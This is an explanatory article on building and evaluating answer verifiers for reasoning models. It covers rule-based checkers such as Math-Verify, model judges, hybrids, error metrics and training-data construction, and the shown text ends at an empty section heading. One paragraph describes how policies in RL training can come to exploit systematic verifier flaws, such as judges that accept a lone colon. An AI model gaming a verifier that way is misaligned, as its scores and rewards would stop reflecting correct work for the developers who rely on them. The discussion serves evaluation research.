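# Model-based answer verifiers for reasoning tasks: building them, testing them and knowing their limits

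## What an answer verifier does

An answer verifier is a language model that checks other models' answers. It reads a question, a reference answer that its users take to be correct, and another model's response. It then outputs a verdict on whether the response's final answer matches the reference. The response may contain thousands of words of reasoning, and the final answer may be a number, a formula, the name of a compound or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

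Developers use verifiers to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. A model's score is the share of its responses that the verifier accepts. A verifier can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on rewards from an automatic check of its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, traces the term RLVR to the training recipe behind the Tülu 3 language models.

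The instructions for such a check can be short. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces a grading prompt for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a benchmark of science olympiad problems. The grader, an ordinary language model, receives the attempted answer and the reference answer and replies YES or NO. It should accept an equivalent algebraic expression, another name for the same compound, or a number that matches the reference after rounding to one decimal place, such as 6.69 for 6.7.

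Some verifiers have a third verdict. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "invalid" for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, and for questions that are themselves faulty. About 7% of their test set falls into this class. They argue that such cases reveal little about whether a model can solve the problem, and that counting them as ordinary failures distorts its score.

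### Finding the answer and comparing it

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, split the task into two steps, which fit into one formula:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here q is the question, r is the response and a is the reference answer. The extraction function ε (epsilon) takes the question and the response and returns the response's final answer. The equivalence function ψ (psi) takes that answer and the reference, and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. E is the verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

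In their account, extraction means listing every candidate answer in the response, scoring how well each suits the question, and keeping the highest-scoring one. The comparison, ψ, depends on the kind of answer. For a mathematical expression, ψ repairs small syntax errors, converts both sides to a common notation, simplifies the algebra, reconciles the units and then checks whether the two are identical. For an answer in ordinary language, it measures how close the two meanings are and accepts the answer if the closeness is above a threshold. For symbols, it maps variants such as "alpha" and "α" to one form.

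Suppose the question is how likely exactly one head is in two tosses of a fair coin, and the reference answer is 1/2. The response begins with the argument that there can be zero, one or two heads, so the probability is 1/3. It then switches to a second argument, that two of the four equally likely outcomes contain exactly one head, and concludes that "the answer is 0.5".

The response contains the candidates 1/3 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues told their human annotators to judge the later answer when a calculation replaces an earlier one, so ε returns 0.5. ψ then compares 0.5 with 1/2 and returns 1, for a verdict of "correct", because the two are equal as numbers even though they differ as strings. Gupta and Joshi use this same pair to show how a checker that matches strings can go wrong. A mistake in either step would have made the verdict wrong. For example, if ε had returned 1/3, ψ would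 have rejected a correct response even though it compared the values correctly.

Under the xVerify guidelines, annotators would have marked the response incorrect if it had wavered between 1/3 and 0.5 without settling on one. If it had stated 0.5 clearly and then broken off while double-checking, they would have taken 0.5 as its final answer.

The extraction step ε in the formula does not take the reference answer as an input. If it did, a model could earn credit by listing guesses, because a search for the reference answer 1/2 would find it in a response that offers both 1/3 and 1/2. The formula describes what the verdict should be, not how a trained verifier computes it. xVerify takes the question, the response and the reference together and outputs a single judgement, and its design does not require it to identify the final answer before using the reference.

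The other is that ψ does not take the question as an input, which makes the formula too simple. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 against 1 + π. The two are not equivalent if the question calls for an exact result, but 1 + 3.14 may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π. Liu and colleagues found the opposite problem in tasks that require simplifying an expression, where an unsimplified formula is mathematically equal to the reference but should still fail. They also note that when a question has several valid answers and the reference lists them all, a response needs to match only one. So ψ should take q as an input too. The FrontierScience-Olympiad prompt leaves the question out, so its rounding rule has to apply to every problem.

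### Tasks that look similar

An answer verifier checks only the final answer, so it accepts a response that reaches the right answer by a bad argument. Process reward models can catch such a response because they judge each step of the solution. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting it is an error if the designer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning. Most designers settle for checking the final answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the instability and cost of process verifiers, which in their view have not proved much better as rewards.

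Judging without a reference is harder because the judge has to work out the answer itself. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve general-purpose models as judges, with and without the reference answer in the prompt, on 2,000 human-labelled responses, half of them correct. Without the reference, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 83.3% to 75.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did not lose accuracy, and it scored below 50% even with the reference. A judge that has the reference can skip most of the problem-solving, but it still needs some mathematics to recognise when two different expressions are equal.

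Rating quality or preference differs even more from verification. A preference model picks the better of two responses, even when both are wrong. Yan and colleagues tested four such models that score between 88% and 93% on RewardBench, a standard test of preference. Given one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, and no reference answer, the models preferred the correct one only 62% to 70% of the time. Other judges give marks out of ten. Choosing a pass mark turns these marks into verdicts, but Chen and colleagues consider this unreliable because the judges weren't trained to make yes-or-no decisions.

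### Counting the errors

To measure a verifier, people label a set of responses by hand and compare its verdicts with their labels. The table below shows invented counts for 100 verdicts.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The 8 wrong answers that the verifier accepts are false acceptances (false positives), and the 6 right answers that it rejects are false rejections (false negatives). All the usual measures come from the table's four inner cells. The last column of the next table gives these measures for the same verifier, with the same rates of false acceptance and false rejection, on a harder set where only 10 of 100 answers are right. There it accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 18 of the 90 wrong ones.

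| Measure | Definition | 60 right, 40 wrong | 10 right, 90 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that agree with the labels | 86% | 81% |
| Precision | share of accepted answers that are right | 87% | 33% |
| Recall | share of right answers that the verifier accepts | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 89% | 49% |
| False-acceptance rate | share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 20% | 20% |
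| False-rejection rate | share of right answers that the verifier rejects | 10% | 10% |
| J | 1 minus both error rates | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Recall is one minus the false-rejection rate. Precision can't be calculated from the false-acceptance rate in the same way, though readers often confuse the two. Here, precision drops from 87% to 33% because wrong answers now outnumber right ones nine to one, even though the false-acceptance rate hasn't risen.

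J, or Youden's index, comes from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a judge by J or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, because neither depends on the share of right answers in the test set.

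Accuracy does change with the share of correct responses, and it can rank a useless verifier above a useful one. A verifier that rejected everything would have 90% accuracy on the harder set above and a J of 0, while the useful verifier has 81% accuracy. VerifyBench-Hard contains 291 correct and 709 incorrect responses, so rejecting everything would score 70.9%, more than the 62.4% that Qwen2.5-72B scored. Zhao and colleagues report that exact string matching scored 70.8% on this set and 50.6% on the balanced VerifyBench, almost exactly what rejecting every response would score on each.

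Collot and colleagues also tested the choice of measure by simulation. In each of 100,000 rounds, they drew three judges with random error rates, used each measure to pick one, and checked whether that judge ranked five models best. Balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges ranged from perfect to worse than chance, so balanced accuracy's advantage may not be as large when choosing between two decent verifiers, which differ much less.

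J also has a limitation, because it gives the two error rates equal weight. Swapping the rates in the example, to 10% false acceptance and 20% false rejection, leaves J at 0.70 but lowers accuracy on the first set from 86% to 84%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out more generally that such a swap changes accuracy unless exactly half the answers are right. It is safest to report both rates alongside J.

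### Errors in a score and errors in a reward

A verifier's errors bias benchmark scores predictably, making weak models look better than they are and strong ones worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected score is J times the true accuracy, plus the false-acceptance rate. In the invented table, the true accuracy is 60% and the verifier reports 0.70 × 60% + 20% = 62%. The two figures are close because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at that accuracy. With the same verifier, a model with a true accuracy of 10% would score 27%, and one with 90% would score 83%.

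Inverting the formula corrects the bias: one subtracts the false-acceptance rate from the raw score and divides the result by J. Both error rates must be estimated from a sample with human labels. For a judge with 30% false acceptances, 10% false rejections and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples narrow the confidence interval for the corrected score to under 10 points, provided the benchmark is very large.

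Comparing two models is easier in one respect. If the verifier has the same error rates on both, the false-acceptance rate cancels out, and the measured gap is J times the true gap. When J is 0.70, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7, and the models are still ranked correctly. But the error rates can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. J was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other, a difference that a single J measured on pooled responses would have hidden. In this subject, a correction that used one set of error rates for both models could rank the wrong one higher and make that result look reliable.

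In RLVR the verdict changes the model that receives it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the verifier's errors are random. As long as J is above 0, training moves the policy (the model in training) towards right answers. A lower J mainly makes this slower, so by their analysis a mediocre verifier adds computing time more than it reduces quality. At 0 the policy drifts, and below 0 it gets worse. Their experiments on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards showed the same boundary at 0.

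Real verifiers, however, make systematic errors, which Gupta and Joshi distinguish from random ones because they depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. They cite language-model judges that can be led to approve a response containing only a colon. This flaw might never matter on a benchmark, because few models would answer with a colon. But in training, a policy that happens to give such a response is rewarded and so gives it more often, until false acceptances that were rare in the verifier's test set make up most of the policy's output. False rejections are less dangerous because they don't reward wrong answers, though they withhold reward from right ones, which slows learning and can lower the final result.

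## Deciding between rules and a model

The usual alternative to a language model is a rule-based checker. It extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. It takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while model-based verifiers err more often by accepting wrong ones. Whether to use a model therefore depends on how many correct answers the rules reject, and how many of those errors could be fixed by improving the rules.

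### How a rule-based checker works

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a widely used checker for mathematics. It uses a list of text patterns, ordered from most specific to most general, to find the final answer in a response. If a pattern matches in several places, Math-Verify tries the last match first and keeps the first match it can parse.

Parsing turns the answer into an object that SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can manipulate. Before parsing, Math-Verify normalises the text by stripping spacing and typesetting commands, dropping units (10 cm becomes 10), turning 10% into 0.1 and repairing common errors in LaTeX, the notation models use for formulas.

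Math-Verify starts with the tests that need the least computation. It checks whether the normalised strings match, and then whether the two expressions have the same structure, so that a + b matches b + a. For numbers, it tests equality to a set precision, so 0.333333 can match 1/3. It can also subtract one expression from the other, simplify, and accept the answer if the result is zero, so x² + x can match x(x + 1). It has separate routines for sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities.

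A right answer can fail at any of these steps. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples from the cruder checker that Math-Verify replaced on a public ranking of open models. The old checker looked for a fixed closing sentence, so it found no answer in a response that ended with a boxed 5. It also failed to parse "100%" and to match 0.333333 with 1/3, although it could parse the decimal. When Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, the average score on 1,324 hard problems rose by 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled their scores.

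Math-Verify deliberately rejects some answers that are mathematically equivalent to the reference. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the response 1 < x < 2, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn credit by copying it from the question.

Rules suffice when a developer can describe every acceptable form of the answer in advance. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to building rule-based checkers, recommends the narrowest rule that covers all valid answers. Multiple-choice letters need only an exact match, text whose formatting is irrelevant needs normalisation first, and decimals need a numeric tolerance. Answers that can take several algebraic forms need symbolic comparison, which should run under a time limit because some expressions make it hang.

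### Repairing the rules first

Better rules can change a score more than most changes to the model under test. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three checkers to the same 4,000 responses by Qwen3-8B to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The simplest looked for a line beginning "Answer:" and compared strings, which produced a score of 18.55%. Most responses had the answer in a box instead, so searching for boxes raised the score to 78.15%. Replacing string comparison with Math-Verify raised it to 96.35%.

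That leaves at most 3.65 points of false rejections for a language model to recover. On the 2024 AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, switching from string matching to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points, because a whole number can be written in few other ways.

Math-Verify also fails to extract some answers. After further training taught Qwen3-8B to write shorter solutions, many of its responses ended with an "Answer:" line and no box. Math-Verify cannot extract a word such as "north" from such a line. A second pass, which copies the text after "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again, recovered 129 of 4,000 responses.

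Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers without labelling any responses. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of these rewrites is therefore a false rejection. Other rewrites changed the value to catch false acceptances. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite and produced 307,420 verdicts.

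Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, and counted rejections separately from crashes and timeouts. The table gives the results for the equivalent rewrites.

| Checker | Accepted | No verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | 12.7% | unreduced forms (52.0%) |
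| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 0% | whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | 0% | whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The cascade never rejected a rewrite that it parsed, so it needs a better parser, not a looser comparison. Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction often accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added. Fixing only its handling of whitespace and punctuation would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. A few lines of code that trim the extracted answer might achieve most of that gain.

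But the 93.0% figure partly reflects the make-up of the test. About half of the rewrites for that configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation, and it rejected 37.2% of them. It rejected a similar share of the rewritten sets (37.5%), but there were only 634 of those. On a benchmark full of set-valued answers, punctuation would account for a much smaller share. The string normaliser, which does no algebra, came first for a similar reason. Judging by the counts, Xin left sets and unreduced forms out of its test because it is not designed to handle them. Xin also warns that real responses do not contain the rewrites in these proportions, so none of the percentages predicts an error on a benchmark.

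The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Every rewrite was right, so one configuration was wrong to reject the answer in each of these cases. Accepting an answer whenever either configuration did would have avoided all of these errors. Hugging Face recommends using both kinds of extraction on responses and calls this the default, whereas Xin treats LaTeX extraction alone as the default. The library may therefore do better as installed than either row of the table suggests.

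Anyone considering a model should therefore first read a sample of the answers that the rules rejected. NVIDIA advises keeping extraction separate from comparison and saving the extracted answer with each verdict. A reader of the log can then tell whether the checker found no answer, failed to parse one, or compared two answers and found them different. Ordinary code can often fix the first two problems.

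### Where rules run out

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors that remain on real responses. They drew questions from four mathematical training sets and one general-science set, which includes physics and finance. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels closely matched two human annotators' labels on 1,000 examples. The table shows the recall of three rule-based checkers on responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model.

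| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The rules had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on general science, so an answer they accepted was almost always correct. But Math-Verify rejected 5% of the correct answers on MATH, 12% on Skywork-OR1 and more than half on general science.

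Cleaning up the answer strings would not prevent some of these rejections. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°, which are equal only if the question asks for an angle. In another, the reference is the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the response is its expanded form, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A programmer could add a rule for each case, but the list would keep growing. Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions that only those models can solve and that have more complicated answers.

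In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 answers that both had accepted found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

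The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, which is easy to mistake for the false-rejection rate. With about a million responses in all, the false-rejection rate would be nearer 10% if most of the others were right and accepted. The share depends on the questions and on the model that answers them. In Huang and colleagues' mathematical data, roughly a sixth of the answers that Math-Verify rejected must have been right, because random guesses of "correct" on those answers were right about 17% of the time.

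Rules do worst on answers with a complicated structure. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. Symbolic comparison failed when a response used m instead of n as the index of an infinite product, or wrote −4in for −4ni with the imaginary unit in a different typeface.

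Principia VerifyBench was built to find out which verifier to trust, using answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 disagreed. The initial sample had 200 answers, 100 accepted only by Math-Verify and 100 only by o3. Two people labelled each answer, and the benchmark kept the 168 on which they agreed. Math-Verify matched the human labels on 5.95% of these items, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, matched them on 95.24%.

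The test includes only items on which exactly one of Math-Verify and o3 is right, so their scores, 5.95% and 94.05%, must add up to 100%. It leaves out the answers on which they agreed, including all the easy ones, so the scores don't measure everyday accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B also judged some responses that it had written itself. Still, the test shows that when Math-Verify and a strong model disagree about answers like these, the model is usually right. The model need not be very large. Qwen3-4B matched the labels on 92.26% of the items, compared with 91.66% for the 32-billion-parameter version of CompassVerifier, which was trained specifically for verification.

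Rules can also accept wrong answers, despite their reputation for precision. The precision and recall published for Principia VerifyBench imply that Math-Verify accepted 88 of the 93 wrong answers in the set. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the items for disagreement, so the result doesn't show how common such errors are, but a developer who assumes that every accepted answer is right won't check for them.

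### Consulting a model only after a rejection

A hybrid verifier runs the rules first and accepts any answer they accept. If the rules reject an answer, a language model makes the final decision. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to do this by outputting "True" or "False". Huang and colleagues used several existing models in the same role, with Math-Verify as the rule-based verifier.

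Four rates determine how a hybrid performs. Let f be the rules' false-acceptance rate and r their false-rejection rate. Of the wrong answers that the rules reject, the model accepts a share g. Of the right answers that the rules reject, the model also rejects a share m. Then:

hybrid false-rejection rate = r × m

hybrid false-acceptance rate = f + (1 − f) × g

Since m is at most 1, adding the model cannot raise the false-rejection rate. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a recall of 0.877, so r was 12.3%. The general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for verification, accepted 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The formula therefore predicts a remaining false-rejection rate of 12.3% × 16%, or about 2.0%, close to the 2.4% that Huang and colleagues measured for the hybrid. Precision fell only from 0.988 to 0.980.

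When the model checks only the answers that the rules reject, adding it cannot lower the false-acceptance rate and may raise it. A hybrid built on Math-Verify would keep all 88 of Math-Verify's false acceptances on Principia VerifyBench, however good the second verifier was. For example, a rule-based checker that drops units will accept 10 m when the correct answer is 10 cm, and one that does not use the question will accept an unsimplified answer to a simplification task. The cascade in Xin's audit accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

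Rules should be stricter in a hybrid of rules and a model than when they are used alone. A developer who relies on rules alone has reason to loosen them, because nothing else will recover a right answer that they reject. In a hybrid, the model rechecks the answers that the rules reject but not those they accept, so the rules should accept only answers that are almost certainly right. Parser failures should also go to the model. To find wrong answers that the rules still accept, the developer can have the model or a person check a sample of the accepted answers.

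By the same formulas, adding the model raises J only if r × (1 − m), the share of right answers that the model recovers, is larger than (1 − f) × g, the share of wrong answers that it newly accepts. If r is 12.3% and the model recovers 84% of those rejected right answers, recall rises by about 10 points, so the model could newly accept about 10% of the wrong answers before J fell. If r is 5%, as on MATH, the same model adds about 4 points of recall and could newly accept only about 4% of the wrong answers.

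The hybrid works less well with a weak model. Huang and colleagues reported precision above 98% for the hybrid, but on Skywork-OR1 it fell to about 95% with several 1.5-billion-parameter models. On the same dataset, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered only a third of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The answers that reach the model are harder to judge than average because the rules have already accepted the easy matches, and many of them require calculation to check.

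A hybrid is still better than a small model on its own. The same DeepSeek model had a recall of 0.72 on Skywork-OR1 when used alone, compared with 0.90 when used after Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues explain that small models sometimes overthink straightforward cases, which the rules would have accepted.

The hybrid also uses less compute than sending every response to a model. TinyV added 6% to the compute needed for training when used for rewards. Huang and colleagues' hybrid, which uses a small model that reasons before its verdict, added 25.7% to training time. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but Xu and colleagues tried a version of TinyV that reasons first and judged it too slow for training.

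### Choosing among the three

Rules alone are the best choice when answers are option letters, whole numbers or decimals with an agreed tolerance, and the prompt fixes where the answer goes. In these cases a model has few errors to correct and can add its own. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances.

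A hybrid suits mixed collections of mathematics questions, where the rules rarely accept a wrong answer but still reject many right ones after the simple repairs. Huang and colleagues recommend it wherever rules lack recall. By their figures, it also suits general science, where Math-Verify had a precision of 0.98 but missed more than half of the right answers.

A model should judge every answer when the answers that rules accept may be wrong. This is likely when correctness depends on the question's wording, such as the unit or form it asks for, or when the answers are as complex as those in Principia VerifyBench. The model then has to be accurate on easy answers as well as hard ones, because no rule will accept a plain match that the model wrongly rejects.

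## Building the training examples

A general-purpose model can judge answers from instructions alone, but a small, cheap verifier usually has to learn the task from examples. Each example consists of a question, a reference answer, a response, and a label that gives the right verdict. Public benchmarks supply the questions and reference answers, and any language model can supply responses, but the labels are expensive. A developer needs tens of thousands of them, far more than people can write at a reasonable cost, so other language models write most of them.

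Three projects built their training examples in much the same way. Chen and colleagues built a dataset called VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning) to train xVerify, and Liu and colleagues built a larger one to train and test CompassVerifier. Feng, An and colleagues (2025, *CoSineVerifier*) trained verifiers for scientific questions that need calculation. The table compares their choices. Its CoSineVerifier column describes the data for the versions that output a verdict immediately.

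| Step | xVerify | CompassVerifier | CoSineVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses collected | 191,600 | 1,325,293 | 1,140,046 |
| Models that wrote them | 19 | 53 | 14 |
| Machine labels | two by GPT-4o | three Qwen2.5 models, then DeepSeek-V3 | nine, from three models |
| Easy cases | kept | dropped if the Qwen models agree | dropped if all nine labels agree |
| Disputed cases | people decide | DeepSeek-V3, then people | majority vote, or o3 if the vote is close |
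| Real training examples | 36,941 | 54,420 | 63,714 |
| Synthetic training examples | 6,263 | 42,412 | 10,000 |
| Total for training | 43,204 | 96,832 | 73,714 |

### Collecting responses

A verifier has to judge answers in many formats, so its training data should include those formats. Chen and colleagues drew on 24 datasets in Chinese, English and other languages, and grouped them into multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification. They prompted the models in eight ways: with or without five worked examples, with or without an instruction to reason step by step, and with or without a fixed closing sentence for the answer. They also kept some responses longer than 6,000 characters, because long reasoning makes the final answer harder to find.

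Liu and colleagues included invalid responses as well as complete ones. Feng and colleagues took many of their questions from mathematics and science competitions, where they had found that verification often fails in practice. Science and mathematics make up 64% of their candidates.

A training set can be less varied than its size suggests. VAR has 1,625 training examples from AMC23, a mathematics competition set with only 40 questions, so many of these examples must share a question and reference answer and differ only in the response.

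The developer also has to settle the labelling rules before labelling starts, because the rules differ between projects in some cases. For instance, a response may state a clear answer and then break off. Under the xVerify guidelines, that answer is still judged. Under the CompassVerifier rules, a clearly truncated response is invalid, and under the instructions that Feng and colleagues gave their verifier, it is incorrect. Merging such datasets without relabelling them would teach the verifier contradictory rules.

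### Labelling, and discarding the easy cases

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label every example twice, using two different prompts that both asked it to reason before giving a verdict. People then checked the training examples where the labels differed, the harder mathematical ones, and all of the test data.

Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o cost $20.15 to judge their test set with reasoning. At that rate, two rounds of machine labelling over the 36,941 training examples would have cost about $250. The human checking took eight annotators three weeks. The annotators saw the question, the response, the reference answer and the range of possible answers, but not GPT-4o's verdict, so they could not defer to it.

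Liu and colleagues had too many responses to treat this way, and most were too easy to be worth keeping. They first filtered them with three small judges, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. These models gave their verdicts without reasoning. On three mathematical datasets, the researchers also used the rule-based checker Math-Verify. They dropped an example if all the verdicts agreed, on the grounds that weak models could already handle it.

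DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the disputed examples under several prompts and reasoned before each verdict. If its verdicts agreed, the example went into the training pool with that label. No single prompt worked for every dataset. For example, the verdicts on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, were reliable only when the instructions were in Chinese.

After software had removed duplicates, proofs, open-ended questions and items with incomplete reference answers, people labelled the roughly 5,000 examples still in dispute. Most of these went into the test set, VerifierBench. In one example that looks trivial, the annotators marked the response √8 correct against a reference answer of 2√2.

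Most of the other disputed responses turned out to be wrong, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect that model judges are biased towards accepting answers. If DeepSeek-V3 has the same bias when its verdicts agree across prompts, some wrong answers will have been labelled correct in the training data.

Feng and colleagues collected nine labels for each candidate, three each from CompassVerifier-32B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. They discarded the roughly 94% of candidates on which all nine labels agreed. If more than three labels differed from the majority, they had OpenAI's o3 judge the example several times. With two possible verdicts, only 5–4 splits meet that condition. They evidently used the majority label for the remaining candidates.

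Discarding the agreed cases also changes the subjects that the verifier studies. The next table gives the share of candidates that were in dispute, calculated from Feng and colleagues' counts. (Their breakdown adds up to 63,374 disputed examples, slightly below the 63,714 in their text.)

| Source | Candidates | Disputed | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KorBench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 9,561 | 5,877 | 61% |
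| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 11,794 | 5,745 | 49% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 60,356 | 8,409 | 14% |
| Science | 452,661 | 20,044 | 4.4% |
| Mathematics | 271,415 | 8,789 | 3.2% |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 52,222 | 308 | 0.6% |
| All sources | 1,140,046 | 63,374 | 5.6% |

The two puzzle sets made up 2% of the candidates but 18% of the disputed examples, while the combined share of science and mathematics fell from 64% to 45%. This is odd for a verifier meant for scientific calculation. A developer who filters by disagreement should check the mix of subjects afterwards and, if necessary, sample more from those the verifier is meant for.

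### Adding synthetic hard cases

Some kinds of difficult case are rare in real responses. Among the disputed cases in Feng and colleagues' data, meaningless repetition accounted for 0.013% of the errors, or about eight examples. All three projects therefore made additional examples, mostly by altering real ones.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for three to five other ways to write each reference answer. The examples in their prompt include "0.5 * pi - 2 * alpha" for π/2 − 2α, and 2.7 × 10³ and "Two thousand seven hundred" for 2700. If the new form is equivalent, the response keeps its original label, correct or incorrect. They also rewrote the final answers in responses this way.

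Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write one to three variants of each formula, for example by rewriting 1/√2 as √2/2. A computer algebra program checked every variant for equivalence, and specialists reviewed some of them. This produced 18,118 examples from 14 scientific and engineering disciplines.

Chen and colleagues varied how answers were stated, for example by changing "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B", putting the B in a box, or adding a colon before it. They combined 20 wordings, 18 ways of enclosing the answer and five kinds of spacing or punctuation into more than 1,000 patterns. For multiple-choice questions, they also replaced the letters with Roman or Arabic numerals and added or removed wrong options. These changes follow fixed patterns, so nobody has to check whether a model preserved the meaning.

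**Truncated and repetitive responses.** One VerifierBench response, to a question about a falling drop of molten lead, breaks off mid-word at "Now, let's find th". It never reaches an answer, so it is labelled "invalid". General-purpose models often missed such cases, and Liu and colleagues wrote a script to find repeated text. For training, they also altered long responses by cutting out parts of the reasoning, such as the first 20%, 40% or 60%, and by changing the tags that mark where it begins and ends. These cuts should not change the verdict if the final answer is intact.

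**Cases built from known errors.** Liu and colleagues had specialists check 5,000 labelled examples and write down why the model judges had gone wrong. A clustering program grouped these explanations, and the team turned the groups into 34 templates, each describing a type of question and a type of mistake. In one, the question asks for an expression that reaches a given total using each number once, and the response reaches the total but repeats a number. A verifier that checks only the total would accept this response. DeepSeek-V3 used the templates to write 24,294 examples, about 700 per template.

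Feng and colleagues gave o3 an example that a verifier had misjudged, along with the type of mistake. o3 then wrote a new question, reference answer, response and label in one step. For later training, they repeated this for four rounds. In each round, they kept only the examples on which their own model's verdict differed from o3's label, and they showed these to o3 in the next round. This produced 9,456 hard examples.

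Keeping only the examples where the model in training disagrees with o3's label also makes label errors more common. In a made-up example, o3 mislabels 3% of examples, and the model judges 85% correctly whether o3's label is right or wrong. The model then disagrees with 85% of the wrong labels but only 15% of the right ones. Of every 10,000 new examples, the loop keeps 255 with wrong labels and 1,455 with right ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to about 15%. The kept examples then guide the next round. An independent check of the kept examples would therefore catch more wrong labels than the same amount of checking before the filter.

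### How much the synthetic examples help

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by training CompassVerifier-7B with and without their two main additions and testing it on VerifierBench.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two additions | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| With equivalent formulas | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| With cases built from known errors | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| With both | 87.5% | 83.4% |

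The gains from the two additions overlap. Separately they add 2.7 and 2.4 points, but together they add 3.5, not 5.1. The results don't show which is better, because the two differ by only 0.3 points and a test of 2,817 items has a sampling error of more than half a point. Each addition also made the training set larger, and no run added the same number of ordinary examples for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

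Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on their 4-billion-parameter verifier. Removing the real examples labelled by majority vote lowered accuracy the most on two of their main benchmarks, and removing the synthetic examples of rare errors also lowered accuracy. Synthetic examples look like a useful supplement, but neither project shows that they can replace disputed examples from real models.

### Keeping test data apart

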